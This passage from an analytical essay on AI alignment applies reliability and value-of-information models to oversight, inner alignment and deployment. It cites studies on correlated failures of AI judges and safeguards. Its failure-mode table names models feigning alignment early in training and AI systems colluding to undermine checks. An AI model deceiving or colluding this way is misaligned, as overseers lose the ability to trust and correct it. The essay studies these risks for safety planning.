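Lin and colleagues' other three-component arrangement, which places a single component in parallel with a series pair, often has this property. In alignment, it could represent the view that a model with sound goals is safe in any case, while a model with bad goals is safe only if both oversight and secure deployment hold. Then

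P = 1 − 0.4 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.95) = 0.942

The ranking depends on the stakes because inner alignment is more likely to fail (probability 0.4) than the pair of oversight and deployment (0.145). If it were less likely to fail than the pair, it would rank first at all stakes. With L = 4, the default is to proceed. Resolving oversight is worth 0.1, deployment 0.05 and inner alignment nothing, because the pair is reliable enough to justify a release even if inner alignment fails. With L = 99, the default is to hold back, and inner alignment is the only component worth resolving, at 0.6. Learning that it works would make success certain, whereas learning that oversight works would raise P only to 0.98, below the threshold of 0.99.

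Even when two components play exactly the same role, the stakes can determine which is more worth inspecting. In an example from Lin and colleagues, one component fails with probability 1% and the other with probability 20%, and the larger system they belong to fails with probability about 1.1%. Finding the unreliable component broken raises the system's failure probability to 3.4%, while finding the reliable one broken raises it to 20%. Inspecting the unreliable component is worth more if repairing the system costs less than 2.5% of what a failure would cost. Above that threshold, inspecting the reliable one is worth more, until repair becomes too expensive to be worthwhile whatever the inspection finds.

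This makes sense because a cheap repair is worth doing even after mildly bad news, which is much more likely to come from checking the unreliable component. An expensive repair is worth doing only after very bad news, which has to come from checking the component that people trusted. In the release decision, the developer holds back instead of making a repair. A developer with a very high threshold is like the engineer with a cheap repair, because it will hold back after a small rise in risk. It can therefore gain more from checking a component that often fails, even if each failure is not very alarming.

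In another kind of mixed case, success requires a certain number of components to hold, no matter which ones. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025), a review of research on how to test systems efficiently, describes these as k-out-of-n systems, which work if at least k of their n components do. Such a system is a series system when k equals n and a parallel system when k is 1.

If an AI system were safe whenever any two of the three components held, P would be 0.939 in the running example. No component's interval contains another's, and each component is the most valuable to learn about at some stakes. With L = 4, learning about oversight is worth 0.115, learning about deployment is worth 0.065, and learning about inner alignment is worth nothing. With L = 99, only inner alignment is worth learning about, at 0.3, because if it held, only one of the other two components, both strong,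 would also have to hold. With L = 1.2, only deployment is worth learning about, at less than 0.001. If deployment failed, success would require both oversight and inner alignment, and the probability that both hold is 0.54, slightly below the threshold of about 0.545.

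## When components stand or fall together

Most of the calculations so far treat the components as independent. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that most current models of AI risk make the same assumption about their inputs, usually without good reason. But inputs can be correlated. For example, an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection.

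The components of alignment could depend on each other in similar ways. Suppose a developer uses AI models to oversee other AI models and trains them all by the same method. If the method instils bad goals, it may instil them in the overseers too, and then inner alignment and oversight fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a version of this problem in software security, where the same kind of model writes, defends and tests a program. If all three models share a blind spot, a flaw can get into the program and stay there. More broadly, the AI researcher Nate Soares believes that humanity's general competence affects every component.

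### The range of joint success

The probabilities of the single components do not determine the joint success probability P. They only confine it to a range. If success requires all n components, P is at most the smallest pᵢ and at least

p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)

or 0 if that is negative. In the running example, oversight fails with probability 0.1, inner alignment with 0.4 and deployment with 0.05. If these failures overlap as much as possible, the other two components fail only when inner alignment does, and P is 0.6. If the failures never overlap, their probabilities add up to 0.55, and P is 0.45. Independence gives 0.513, between the two.

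This range can be wide enough to change the decision. If the loss from failure equals the gain from success, the threshold is 0.5, so a developer should proceed when P is 0.513 or 0.6 but hold back when it is 0.45.

The formulas for the conjunctive model still apply, because they do not assume independence. With L = 4 and a threshold of 0.8, the default is to hold back throughout the range, but the value of learning varies a lot. Resolving inner alignment is worth 0.165 under independence, 0.6 if the failures overlap as much as possible, and nothing if they never overlap. In the last case the components are negatively dependent, so good news about one is bad news about another. This could happen if a developer with a fixed budget had to neglect one component to strengthen another.

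### Two weak links

Dependence can matter even more when two components are weak. Suppose the probability that oversight holds is 0.7 instead of 0.9, while inner alignment stays at 0.6, deployment at 0.95 and L at 4. P is then 0.399 if the components are independent and 0.6 under the strongest positive dependence.

| Component | P after good news, independent | Value, independent | P after good news, strongest dependence | Value, strongest dependence |
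|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | 0.57 | 0 | 0.857 | 0.2 |
| Inner alignment | 0.665 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Secure deployment | 0.42 | 0 | 0.632 | 0 |

Under independence, no single component is worth resolving, because good news about one weak link leaves the other in place.

Under the strongest dependence, inner alignment never holds unless oversight does. Learning that oversight holds therefore raises the probability of inner alignment from 0.6 to about 0.86 (0.6 / 0.7). It also makes secure deployment certain, since that fails only when oversight does. This is enough to justify proceeding. Learning that inner alignment holds is even better news, because it holds only when everything else does. Learning whether it holds is therefore worth as much as knowing whether the whole system would succeed.

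Weaker dependence can be enough. Suppose only oversight and inner alignment depend on each other. Lin and colleagues give a formula for the probability that two components both hold:

p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) × p₂ × (1 − p₂))

The correlation between the two components, ρ, is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always hold or fail together. Learning whether inner alignment holds has value only when ρ exceeds about 0.38, and learning whether oversight holds has value only when ρ exceeds about 0.75. In this example ρ cannot exceed about 0.8, because components with different probabilities of holding cannot always hold or fail together.

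The analysis above applies to someone who holds back by default. For someone who proceeds by default, resolving a component is still worth (1 − pᵢ) × L, because one failed component is enough for alignment to fail, however the components are linked.

### Learning about a common cause

When components depend on each other because of a common cause, learning about that cause may be worth more than learning about any one component. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a developer's basic approach to training and testing is sound. If it is, oversight and inner alignment each hold with probability 0.95, and deployment is certain to be secure. If it isn't, oversight holds with probability 0.45, inner alignment holds with probability 0.25, and deployment is secure with probability 0.9. Suppose also that the components are independent once we know whether the approach is sound.

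Averaged over the two cases, the probabilities are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.95, as before, and P is about 0.5. Learning that the approach is sound raises P to about 0.9, which justifies proceeding, with an expected payoff of about 0.51. The approach is sound half the time, so resolving the common cause is worth about 0.26. Resolving inner alignment is worth only 0.11, and resolving either of the other components is worth nothing. Inner alignment is less informative than the common cause because a model could end up with good goals by luck, despite an unsound approach, and the other components would then probably be weak.

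The theorem that ranks the weakest component first still holds, because it compares only components and the common cause is not a component. But learning about a component is sometimes worth more than learning about the common cause. With L = 0.5, the default is to proceed, and resolving the cause is worth about 0.17, compared with 0.2 for inner alignment. Failure is certain without inner alignment, while a developer with an unsound approach still has a 10% chance of success, so stopping after bad news about the approach avoids a smaller expected loss.

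### Backups that fail together

Positive dependence raises P when success requires every component, but lowers it when one is enough. If one is enough in the running example, and oversight's probability of success is back at 0.9, all three components fail with probability 0.002 when they are independent. When their failures overlap as much as possible, that probability is 0.05, the same as for deployment alone, so the other two components add no protection.

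Checking the backups is also more useful when failures overlap. With L = 4, no component in the disjunctive model is worth resolving under independence. Under the strongest positive dependence, resolving deployment is worth 0.2 and resolving oversight is worth 0.15. If deployment fails, the others have failed as well, so learning that it fails is now a reason to stop.

Dung and Mai make the same point about their ten safety techniques, each of which fails with probability 0.1. If the failures are perfectly correlated, so that the techniques all fail together, the probability that all ten fail is still 0.1, rather than the one in ten billion it would be if the failures were independent. The ten techniques together would then be ten times as likely to fail as a single technique with a failure probability of 0.01.

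Even a small shared risk can undo most of the benefit of redundancy. Suppose ten techniques each have a 10% overall chance of failing, which includes a 1% chance of a condition that defeats all ten, and that they otherwise fail independently. The probability that all ten fail is then almost exactly 1%, a hundred million times higher than if their failures were fully independent. Adding an eleventh technique with the same weakness would make almost no difference. *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a paper in NASA's technical archive, gives the general rule that redundancy cannot bring the probability of failure below that of the common cause.

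A condition like this is a shared failure mode. It acts as a series component inside a parallel system, because success requires the condition to be absent and at least one technique to work. With L = 4, the default is to proceed, and learning whether the condition is present is worth 0.01 × 4 = 0.04. Learning whether any one of the ten techniques works is worth nothing, because bad news would only lower P from 0.99 to 0.9 and we would still proceed. Learning about the shared condition remains most valuable unless the loss from failure is more than about two billion times the gain from success.

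### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai judged seven real alignment techniques against seven failure modes to find out how much the techniques have in common. They use "failure mode" to mean circumstances in which a technique has a real chance of failing to keep an AI system safe.

Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train AI models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and training steers the model towards outputs they prefer. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI model supplies some or all of the ratings, following written principles. Weak-to-strong training uses a weaker supervisor to train a more capable model, in the hope that the model will outperform its supervisor.

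The other four are more varied. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. Representation engineering finds and changes the patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. In iterated amplification, a person breaks hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs, and training then builds their combined skill into a stronger AI. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions but does not pursue goals of its own.

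The failure modes are general conditions that could affect many techniques:

- Safety tax: the technique costs so much, in money or performance, that developers may not use it.
- Capability jumps: AI becomes extremely capable, or improves very suddenly.
- Early deception: models start pretending to be aligned early in their training.
- Collusion: AI systems work together to undermine a technique that relies on some of them to check others.
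- Emergent misalignment: training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other ways.
- Hard evaluation: judging a piece of work is not much easier than producing it.
- Dangerous generalisation: a model behaves well in training but badly in new situations.

The table shows their verdicts. "Yes" means that the technique is vulnerable.

| Technique | Safety tax | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Dangerous generalisation |
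|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLAIF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

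Dung and Mai based these verdicts on how each technique works and on published results. They judged RLHF safe from collusion because all its feedback comes from people, and no small group of them has much influence. They judged it vulnerable to emergent misalignment because researchers have produced the effect in models trained with RLHF. They found no demonstration that RLAIF works when the AI giving feedback is much weaker than the model in training, so a sudden jump in capability could make it fail.

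Formal results show that honest strategies can win in debate, and Dung and Mai infer from these that a successful debate could expose a deceptive model. But they doubt that human judges could follow a debate between far more capable systems, just as gorillas could not judge a debate between people. Representation engineering could probably counter emergent misalignment, which researchers have traced to internal patterns that resemble "evil" personas. But the technique might also teach a model to deceive more effectively.

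RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training, the three techniques that fit easily into current training, share almost all their failure modes. All three have five in common, and RLAIF and weak-to-strong training are also both vulnerable to collusion. Any one of the five could defeat all three techniques, so a developer that used them together would not have three independent backups. In the model, this is a parallel system with five shared conditions in series.

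Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, since dangerous generalisation is the only failure mode they share. But Dung and Mai knew of no state-of-the-art general system trained with debate, so it is uncertain whether developers could combine the two in practice.

Dangerous generalisation threatens every technique except Scientist AI, which developers have little incentive to adopt because its systems would probably be less capable. All the protections that developers would use may therefore share this failure mode. That makes it a strong candidate to resolve first, though the table does not include its likelihood.

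Some of the verdicts in the table are doubtful because they don't match the paper's text. Dung and Mai mark iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but warn in the text that the AIs working on different subtasks may be prone to both. They also mark capability jumps as unclear for Scientist AI, but call them a failure mode in the text.

The table records Dung and Mai's exploratory judgements, and they measured no correlations. A "yes" can stand for anything from a small chance of failure to near certainty, so two techniques with identical rows might still fail on different occasions. The choice of failure modes also favours finding overlap, because Dung and Mai concentrated on general conditions and left out weaknesses specific to one technique, such as the possibility that debaters can persuade people of falsehoods more easily than of truths. They also left out monitoring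 and other measures that limit the harm a misaligned model can do, though they consider these promising because these work so differently. The table therefore has little bearing on whether secure deployment would fail together with inner alignment.

### Measured correlations

Bengio and colleagues report that developers use several safeguards at once because each has limitations. Several studies from 2026 measured how often such safeguards fail together. Most tested AI judges, so their results are mainly evidence about redundancy within oversight.

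Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested gates that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions they should have blocked. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same action about 1.1% of the time, but they did so 5.2% of the time, which implies a correlation of about 0.43. When one of the judges was paired with a set of fixed rules, the pair missed only 1.3% of the actions, close to the 1.4% expected under independence. But this was just seven actions, and Yang's formal tests did not establish that the errors of the judge and the rules were independent.

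Using judges from different companies may not reduce shared errors much. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked leading models from three providers to pick the better of two answers. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At that correlation, two monitors that each fail with probability 0.1 would fail together with probability 0.06 instead of 0.01. Learning that one had failed would raise the probability that the other had failed from 0.1 to 0.6.

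Mixing stronger and weaker models did more to reduce the correlation between errors. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of a leading model and a small open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, had an average correlation of only 0.07. Small open-weight models still shared many errors with each other, so a panel of ten such judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges.

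Correlations between pairs of protections do not determine how often all of them fail at once. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) refers to a proof of this for panels of AI judges. For example, if three protections each fail half the time and every pair is uncorrelated, all three could fail together a quarter of the time, or never. If the three were fully independent, they would all fail together one eighth of the time.

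It is therefore better to count joint failures directly where possible. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) did this for nine models from seven families. The models judged how pairs of sentences relate, and their answers were compared with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, when independent errors would have produced less than 0.1%. Agreement among all nine was still useful evidence, but much weaker than it would have been if their errors were independent.

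Redundancy can still help when failures are correlated. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote versions of the same program, which often failed on the same inputs. In the new experiment, AI coding agents wrote 48 versions. Out of a million test inputs, 429 caused at least two versions to fail, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent. Yet when the researchers combined the versions in threes and let them vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131.

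They traced many of the shared failures to parts of the specification that were especially hard or ambiguous. Difficult cases are also a common cause, but researchers disagree about how much they explain. Kohli attributes only about 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy to difficulty, as measured by disagreement among people. Yang attributes 32% to 62% of the excess joint failures to difficulty, depending on the method, and concludes that the data are not enough to determine the share. The cause of the failures does not change P, but it affects what is worth studying. If hard cases are the cause, a developer needs to know how often they will arise in use. If the judges share a blind spot even on ordinary cases, the developer needs to find out what it is.

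Correlation is hardest to measure among the protections people most want to rely on, because strong protections fail too rarely to show whether their failures coincide. For this reason, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) used a weakly protected model for the main experiment in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, which tested seven safeguards meant to stop a model from complying with harmful requests. Difficulty explained much of the correlation they found, and they could not show that any pair of safeguards shared a weakness beyond that of the underlying model. When they had enough data to compare, estimates based on testing the safeguards one at a time always understated how often the whole set failed.

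## Learning about several components, and in what order

Most research programmes study more than one component, and a programme's value rarely equals the sum of its studies' separate values. In the conjunctive model with L = 4, learning whether oversight holds is worth nothing and learning whether inner alignment holds is worth 0.165, yet learning both is worth 0.405. Both hold with probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. If they do, only deployment is still in doubt, so P is 0.95 and proceeding has an expected payoff of 0.95 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.75. Learning both is therefore worth 0.54 × 0.75 = 0.405.

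The formulas for single components extend to groups. Let G be the probability that every component in a group holds. Resolving the whole group is worth

- (B + L) × the larger of 0 and (P − t × G), if the default is to hold back
- (1 − G) × L, if the default is to proceed

The table applies them to the running example and to the case of two weak links, where oversight holds with probability 0.7 instead of 0.9. The components are independent in both cases.

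| Components resolved | Running example, L = 4 | Two weak links, L = 4 | Running example, L = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Inner alignment | 0.165 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Secure deployment | 0 | 0 | 0.025 |
| Oversight and inner alignment | 0.405 | 0.315 | 0.23 |
| Oversight and deployment | 0 | 0 | 0.0725 |
| Inner alignment and deployment | 0.285 | 0 | 0.215 |
| All three | 0.513 | 0.399 | 0.2435 |

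### Complements and substitutes

Two findings are complements if they are worth more together than the sum of their separate values, and substitutes if they are worth less. With L = 4, findings about oversight and inner alignment are complements. This is clearest with two weak links, where no single finding has any value on its own but the pair is worth 0.315, because only good news about both can justify a release.

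With L = 0.5, the default is to proceed and the findings are substitutes. Their separate values add up to 0.275, but resolving all three components is worth only 0.2435. Two studies may each expose a fatal flaw in the same release, but the developer can cancel it only once, so adding the separate values counts some avoided losses twice. The amount of double counting depends on how often the components fail together. If they never do, resolving all three is worth the full 0.275. If their failures overlap as much as possible, resolving all three is worth 0.2, the same as resolving inner alignment alone.

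In the conjunctive model, findings tend to be complements for a pessimist, who may need several pieces of good news to change plans. They are substitutes for an optimist, who needs only one piece of bad news.

The disjunctive model reverses this. A single piece of good news can convince a pessimist to release, so with L = 999, the separate values of the three components add up to 2.45, but resolving all of them is worth only 0.998. An optimist needs bad news about several components before giving up on a release, so with L = 4, no single component is worth resolving, but resolving oversight and deployment together is worth 0.005.

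Both patterns can occur in one system. Suppose again that deployment is a bottleneck and that oversight and inner alignment can replace each other, with L = 4. Resolving both oversight and inner alignment is worth 0.16, which is more than the sum of their separate values, 0.115 for oversight and 0 for inner alignment. Resolving both deployment and oversight is worth 0.295, which is less than the sum of their separate values, 0.315.

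In the conjunctive model, the two findings can also be substitutes for pessimists who are close to changing their minds. With L = 1.1, the threshold is about 0.524, just above the P of 0.513. The default is still to hold back, but good news about either oversight or inner alignment would be enough to justify a release. The findings are worth about 0.087 and 0.417 separately and 0.483 together, slightly less than their sum. They become complements once L exceeds about 1.15.

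### Why there is no general rule of diminishing returns

A measure of value is submodular if having more already never makes an addition worth more. This makes planning much easier, because someone limited to a fixed number of observations can repeatedly pick whichever one adds the most and be guaranteed at least 63% of the best achievable value. But Krause and Guestrin (2014) prove in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* that the value of information is not submodular in general.

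Their counterexample involves guessing a label that is equally likely to be +1 or −1. A right guess scores 1, a wrong guess scores −3, and declining to guess scores 0. Two independent clues are each right three times out of four. After one clue, a guess has an expected score of 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, no better than declining, so either clue alone is worth nothing. With both clues, one can guess only when they agree, which gives an expected score of 6/16. Lin and colleagues likewise conclude that, for inspections, picking components greedily does not guarantee a nearly optimal plan.

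Whether two findings are complements depends on both the findings and the decision. The economists Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer had earlier studied when two sources are complements, or substitutes, in every possible decision. *Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) instead defines the terms relative to a particular decision. For a commuter deciding whether to carry an umbrella, a barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes. Temperature and dew point are complements, because rain is likely when the two are close together, and neither reading alone shows whether they are. Chen and Waggoner also asked whether any nontrivial findings are substitutes in every decision, and their answer is largely negative. In the running example, changing L from 4 to 0.5 turns the same two findings from complements into substitutes.

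They found that complements are much harder to choose among than substitutes. Efficient methods achieve the 63% guarantee for substitutes, but no efficient method can guarantee any fraction of the best value for complements, even if the pieces of information are independent coin flips. This hardly matters with three components, because anyone can work out all the combinations, as in the table above, but it would matter for a funder with a hundred proposals.

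*All Substitution Is Local* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) proves that if none of a study's possible results would change the decision, doing that study first can never lower the expected value of another study, but can raise it. With L = 4, the oversight study cannot change the decision by itself. But if oversight turns out to hold, which has a probability of 0.9, resolving inner alignment is worth 0.45 instead of 0.165. Doing the oversight study first therefore raises the expected value of resolving inner alignment from 0.165 to 0.405.

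The result also means that a study can lower the value of another only if it could change the decision by itself, though even then it may not. In one example in *All Substitution Is Local*, a decision maker has a safe option and two risky ones, and each of two sources could lead the decision maker to give up the safe option. Consulting the first source still makes the second 2.25 times as valuable, because the two sources bear on different risky options. The go/no-go decision has only one boundary, between going ahead and not, so studies that could each change the decision are more likely to lower each other's value.

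### Judging studies one at a time

A funder who assesses proposals separately can reject studies that are together worth more than they cost. Suppose there are two weak links and a study of either costs 0.1, on the same scale as B. Each study alone is worth nothing, so the funder rejects both, although together they are worth 0.315 and cost 0.2. The same thing happens if one funder handles oversight, another handles inner alignment, and each assumes the other's component will remain as doubtful as it is now.

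An optimistic funder can make the opposite mistake and fund a study that adds less than it costs. With L = 0.5, a deployment study that costs 0.02 is worth 0.025 alone, but it adds only 0.0135 if the funder is also paying for the other two studies.

Conti and Claxton (2008), in *Dimensions of Design Space*, found both effects in a real decision about zanamivir, a flu drug. They estimated that it would cost £51,700 for each extra year of life in full health, so a health service willing to pay up to £40,000 would reject it by default. At that limit, a clinical trial would be worth £69,600 and a survey of patients' quality of life £121,000, net of research costs other than fixed ones. Doing both would be worth £433,800, more than twice the sum of their separate values. A third study, on how common flu and its complications are among patients with symptoms, would not be worth doing alone, even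 with a single patient. But the best portfolio, worth £524,200, included this study with 387 patients.

With a limit of £60,000, the health service would adopt the drug by default, and the studies became substitutes. Their separate values added up to about £2.25 million, while the two together were worth £1.69 million. They were also substitutes at £50,000, where the health service would still narrowly reject the drug by default. The £50,000 case matches the alignment example with L = 1.1, in which the decision maker holds back but is close to proceeding.

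Assessing each step separately can mislead a whole field as well as a single funder. Liang and Mu (2018), in *Overabundant Information and Learning Traps*, model a community whose members take turns choosing a source of information and pass on what they learn. In some cases the community ends up learning as fast as possible, but in others it gets stuck on inferior sources because what its members already know keeps making those sources look like the best next choice.

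Running studies in sequence can make a programme cheaper. With two weak links, the funder could study inner alignment first and pay for the oversight study only if inner alignment holds. The expected cost falls from 0.2 to 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.16, and the programme is still worth 0.315, because the oversight study would be pointless if the first study found that inner alignment fails. *Exploring the Research Decision Space* (Griffin, Welton and Claxton, 2010) examines this advantage in medical research and points out that a question with little value in a one-off study may have a high value as part of a sequence. So a funder should consider what a first study would make possible, as well as what it would achieve on its own.

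### The cheapest order

Suppose a developer wants to find out for certain whether a series system works, and can test the components one at a time. The first failure settles the question, so testing stops there. The cheapest plan on average is to test the components in increasing order of

cost of the test / probability that the component fails

Tests that use few resources should come early, and so should tests that are likely to end the process. Ünlüyurt gives this rule in his review, and *Max-Throughput for (Conservative) k-of-n Testing* (2011) calls it well known.

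The proof takes any order and swaps two neighbours. Let components i and j be next to each other, with test costs cᵢ and cⱼ, and let R be the probability that everything before them passes. The swap does not affect the cost of earlier tests. It does not affect the expected cost of later tests either, because the developer reaches those only if i and j both pass, whichever comes first. The two tests themselves have an expected cost of

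- R × (cᵢ + pᵢ × cⱼ) if i comes first
- R × (cⱼ + pⱼ × cᵢ) if j comes first

Putting i first is cheaper when cᵢ + pᵢ × cⱼ is less than cⱼ + pⱼ × cᵢ. Collecting the terms gives cᵢ × (1 − pⱼ) < cⱼ × (1 − pᵢ), which is the same as

cᵢ / (1 − pᵢ) < cⱼ / (1 − pⱼ)

Any order that breaks the rule has at least one neighbouring pair the wrong way round, and swapping that pair saves money. Repeating these swaps eventually produces the rule's order, so no other order is cheaper. Adapting the plan to earlier results would not help, because the developer continues only if every earlier result was a pass.

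*A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis* (2013) uses a similar comparison for a related problem, in which an engineer has to find the one faulty part in a system that has already failed.

In the running example, suppose that testing oversight costs 1, inner alignment 6 and deployment 1, where one unit of cost is a hundredth of B. The ratios of cost to probability of failure are 1 / 0.1 = 10 for oversight, 6 / 0.4 = 15 for inner alignment and 1 / 0.05 = 20 for deployment. Oversight has the lowest ratio, so it goes first, even though inner alignment is more likely to fail. Testing oversight, then inner alignment, then deployment has an expected cost of 1 + 0.9 × 6 + 0.54 × 1 = 6.94. Starting with inner alignment, followed by oversight and deployment, would cost 6 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.54 × 1 = 7.14.

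If the tests all cost the same, the developer should test the weakest component first, which is also the one to choose when they can learn about only one. With unequal costs, the best component to test first can differ from the best one to learn about alone. Inner alignment is still the better single choice when L = 4, because learning about oversight alone is worth nothing. But a developer who intends to test everything should start with oversight, because one time in ten the result makes the expensive test unnecessary.

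In a parallel system, testing can stop as soon as one component is found to hold, so the rule divides the cost of each test by the probability that the component holds. Deployment is tested first, then oversight, then inner alignment, at an expected cost of only 1.08. The developer would need the expensive inner alignment test only if deployment and oversight both failed theirs.

Ünlüyurt also describes how to combine the two orders for systems that work when at least k of their n components do. The tester ranks the components in both orders, then next tests any component that is among the first n − k + 1 in the series order and the first k in the parallel order. There is always at least one, because the sizes of the two groups add up to n + 1 and there are only n components.

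If any two of the three components are enough, the developer tests oversight first, because it is the only one in both groups. If oversight holds, one more success is enough, so the developer tests deployment next. If oversight fails, both of the others must hold, so the developer tests inner alignment next, because it is the better place to look for a second failure. The expected cost of testing in this order is 2.83.

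### Where the rule breaks down

The proof assumes that the components are independent, that test results are always correct and that each test has a fixed cost. It also assumes that the developer knows the probabilities and can run the tests in any order.

Dependence can change the best order. If the failures in the running example overlap as much as possible, inner alignment never holds unless the other two components do. Testing it first therefore settles whether all three hold, at a cost of 6, while starting with oversight has an expected cost of 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4. Ünlüyurt reports that finding the best order for dependent components is NP-complete even in a series system, so no known method solves every large case quickly. However, an efficient method can find an order whose expected cost is at most four times the minimum.

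If the tests are fallible, a developer may still be wrong about a system whose components all pass, and has to decide how much testing is enough. Ünlüyurt describes studies that assign a penalty to a wrong verdict or limit its probability, and others that allow repeat tests. The penalty matters a great deal in alignment, because wrongly concluding that a system is safe is far worse than having to run another test.

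Costs may depend on how a developer groups the tests. If each round of testing costs an extra 1 to set up, however many tests it contains, then testing one component at a time in the original order costs 9.38 on average. The lowest-cost plan is to test inner alignment first and, if it holds, test the other two components together. This costs 7 + 0.6 × 3 = 8.8 on average.

Errors in the probabilities can matter too. Oversight goes before inner alignment if its probability of holding is 0.9, but not if it is 0.94, which raises its ratio to about 17. *Distributionally Robust k-of-n Sequential Testing* (2026) studies how to keep the worst-case expected cost low when only a range is known for each probability. For a series system, the developer should apply the ratio rule with the highest plausible probability for each component, because the expected cost is highest when components are likely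 to pass and fewer tests end the process early.

Some tests cannot start until others have finished. Suppose a developer can test oversight only on a system already running in a secure environment, so the deployment test has to come first. Together, the two tests have an expected cost of 1 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.95 and find a failure with probability 0.145, a ratio of about 13.4. This is lower than the ratio of 15 for inner alignment, so the pair goes first, at a total expected cost of 7.08. The deployment test moves from last place to first because it makes the oversight test possible. *Optimal sequential inspections of reliability systems subject to parallel-chain precedence constraints* (1999) presents optimal plans for series and parallel systems whose tests form separate chains like this one. Ünlüyurt reports that with arbitrary precedence constraints, even the series problem is NP-complete.

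### Stopping when the decision is clear

The ratio rule minimizes the cost of learning whether a system works, but a decision maker only needs to know whether to proceed, which may take fewer tests. In the conjunctive model, suppose oversight and inner alignment have both passed, so that P is 0.95. Proceeding is then the default whether L is 4 or 0.5. Testing deployment as well is worth 0.05 × L, which is 0.2 when L is 4 and 0.025 when L is 0.5. If that test cost 0.03 instead of 0.01, a developer facing the larger loss should still run it, but one facing the smaller loss should release the system without it.

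Sometimes no testing is worthwhile. In the disjunctive model with L = 4, even the lowest-cost sequence of tests has an expected cost of 1.08 units, or 0.0108. Knowing for certain whether the system works is worth only 0.008, so the developer should proceed without testing.

A pessimist faces a different risk: paying for the first tests in a sequence but never reaching the one needed to change the decision. In the conjunctive model with L = 4, the ratio rule puts the cheap oversight test first. If nobody manages to build a usable test of inner alignment, P is only 0.6 even when oversight and deployment both pass, and the decision maker still holds back. The cheap tests were worth running only as steps towards the expensive one, so a funder should find out whether the expensive test is feasible before paying for them, even though the ratio rule would leave it until later.

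## Is alignment success conjunctive or disjunctive?

To tell which component is worth resolving, a funder needs a view about which model is right. People who work on AI risk disagree about this, sometimes without noticing. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes a listener's account of one such disagreement in a long interview. According to the listener, the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, thought of human extinction as the end of a chain of events, any of which might not happen, while his guest, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, thought of survival that way.

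The vocabulary can be confusing because most of these writers describe catastrophe instead of success. If success needs every component, a single failure is enough for catastrophe, so anyone who calls catastrophe disjunctive is saying that success is conjunctive.

### Survival as a chain

Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, puts the chance of ruin above 90% within our lifetimes. He is writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across the whole range of intellectual work, and he counts only misalignment, leaving out misuse. His reason is that a lot has to go right at the same time:

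- The state of the world has to allow a good outcome. Some way of using early AGI must be able to prevent disaster, a leading organisation must know and accept it, and that organisation must have enough time, which probably means no close rivals or very cautious ones. Governments must not get in the way.
- Researchers have to solve technical alignment. They must see every lethal problem early enough to fix it, and do much of the work before there is an AGI to study.
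- The organisation that gets there first has to function well. It must tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, notice warning signs, and avoid leaks and splits that would spread the technology.

But Soares doesn't think this is a strict chain. He says some items trade off, since a good enough technical solution might make up for badly run teams or poor global coordination. Humanity might also avoid the problem, for instance by making working computer copies of human brains before anyone builds AGI. He also accepts that the items are correlated, because a civilisation that can solve one is more likely to be able to solve the others.

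The correlation sets a minimum probability of survival. Suppose humanity has an even chance of clearing each of ten hurdles. If the hurdles are independent, the chance of clearing them all is about one in a thousand. But if there is a 10% chance that humanity is competent enough to clear every hurdle, survival is at least 10% likely, and adding ten more hurdles would not change that.

This makes the length of the list less important than it looks. Soares's estimate rests mainly on his low opinion of humanity's competence. He says the only thing he knows of that could defeat his argument is humanity rapidly becoming much more competent about AGI than it seems to be about everything else. He points to the US government's response to COVID-19, when it banned private testing and confiscated protective equipment that states had bought. Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy,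 replies in Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that he finds a related point about the pandemic fairly compelling. But he also brings up Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, much smaller disasters that helped to turn countries away from nuclear power. Two examples cannot settle how competently the world would respond to dangerous AI, but they are evidence about a common cause of success and failure, and learning about a common cause can be worth more than learning about any one component.

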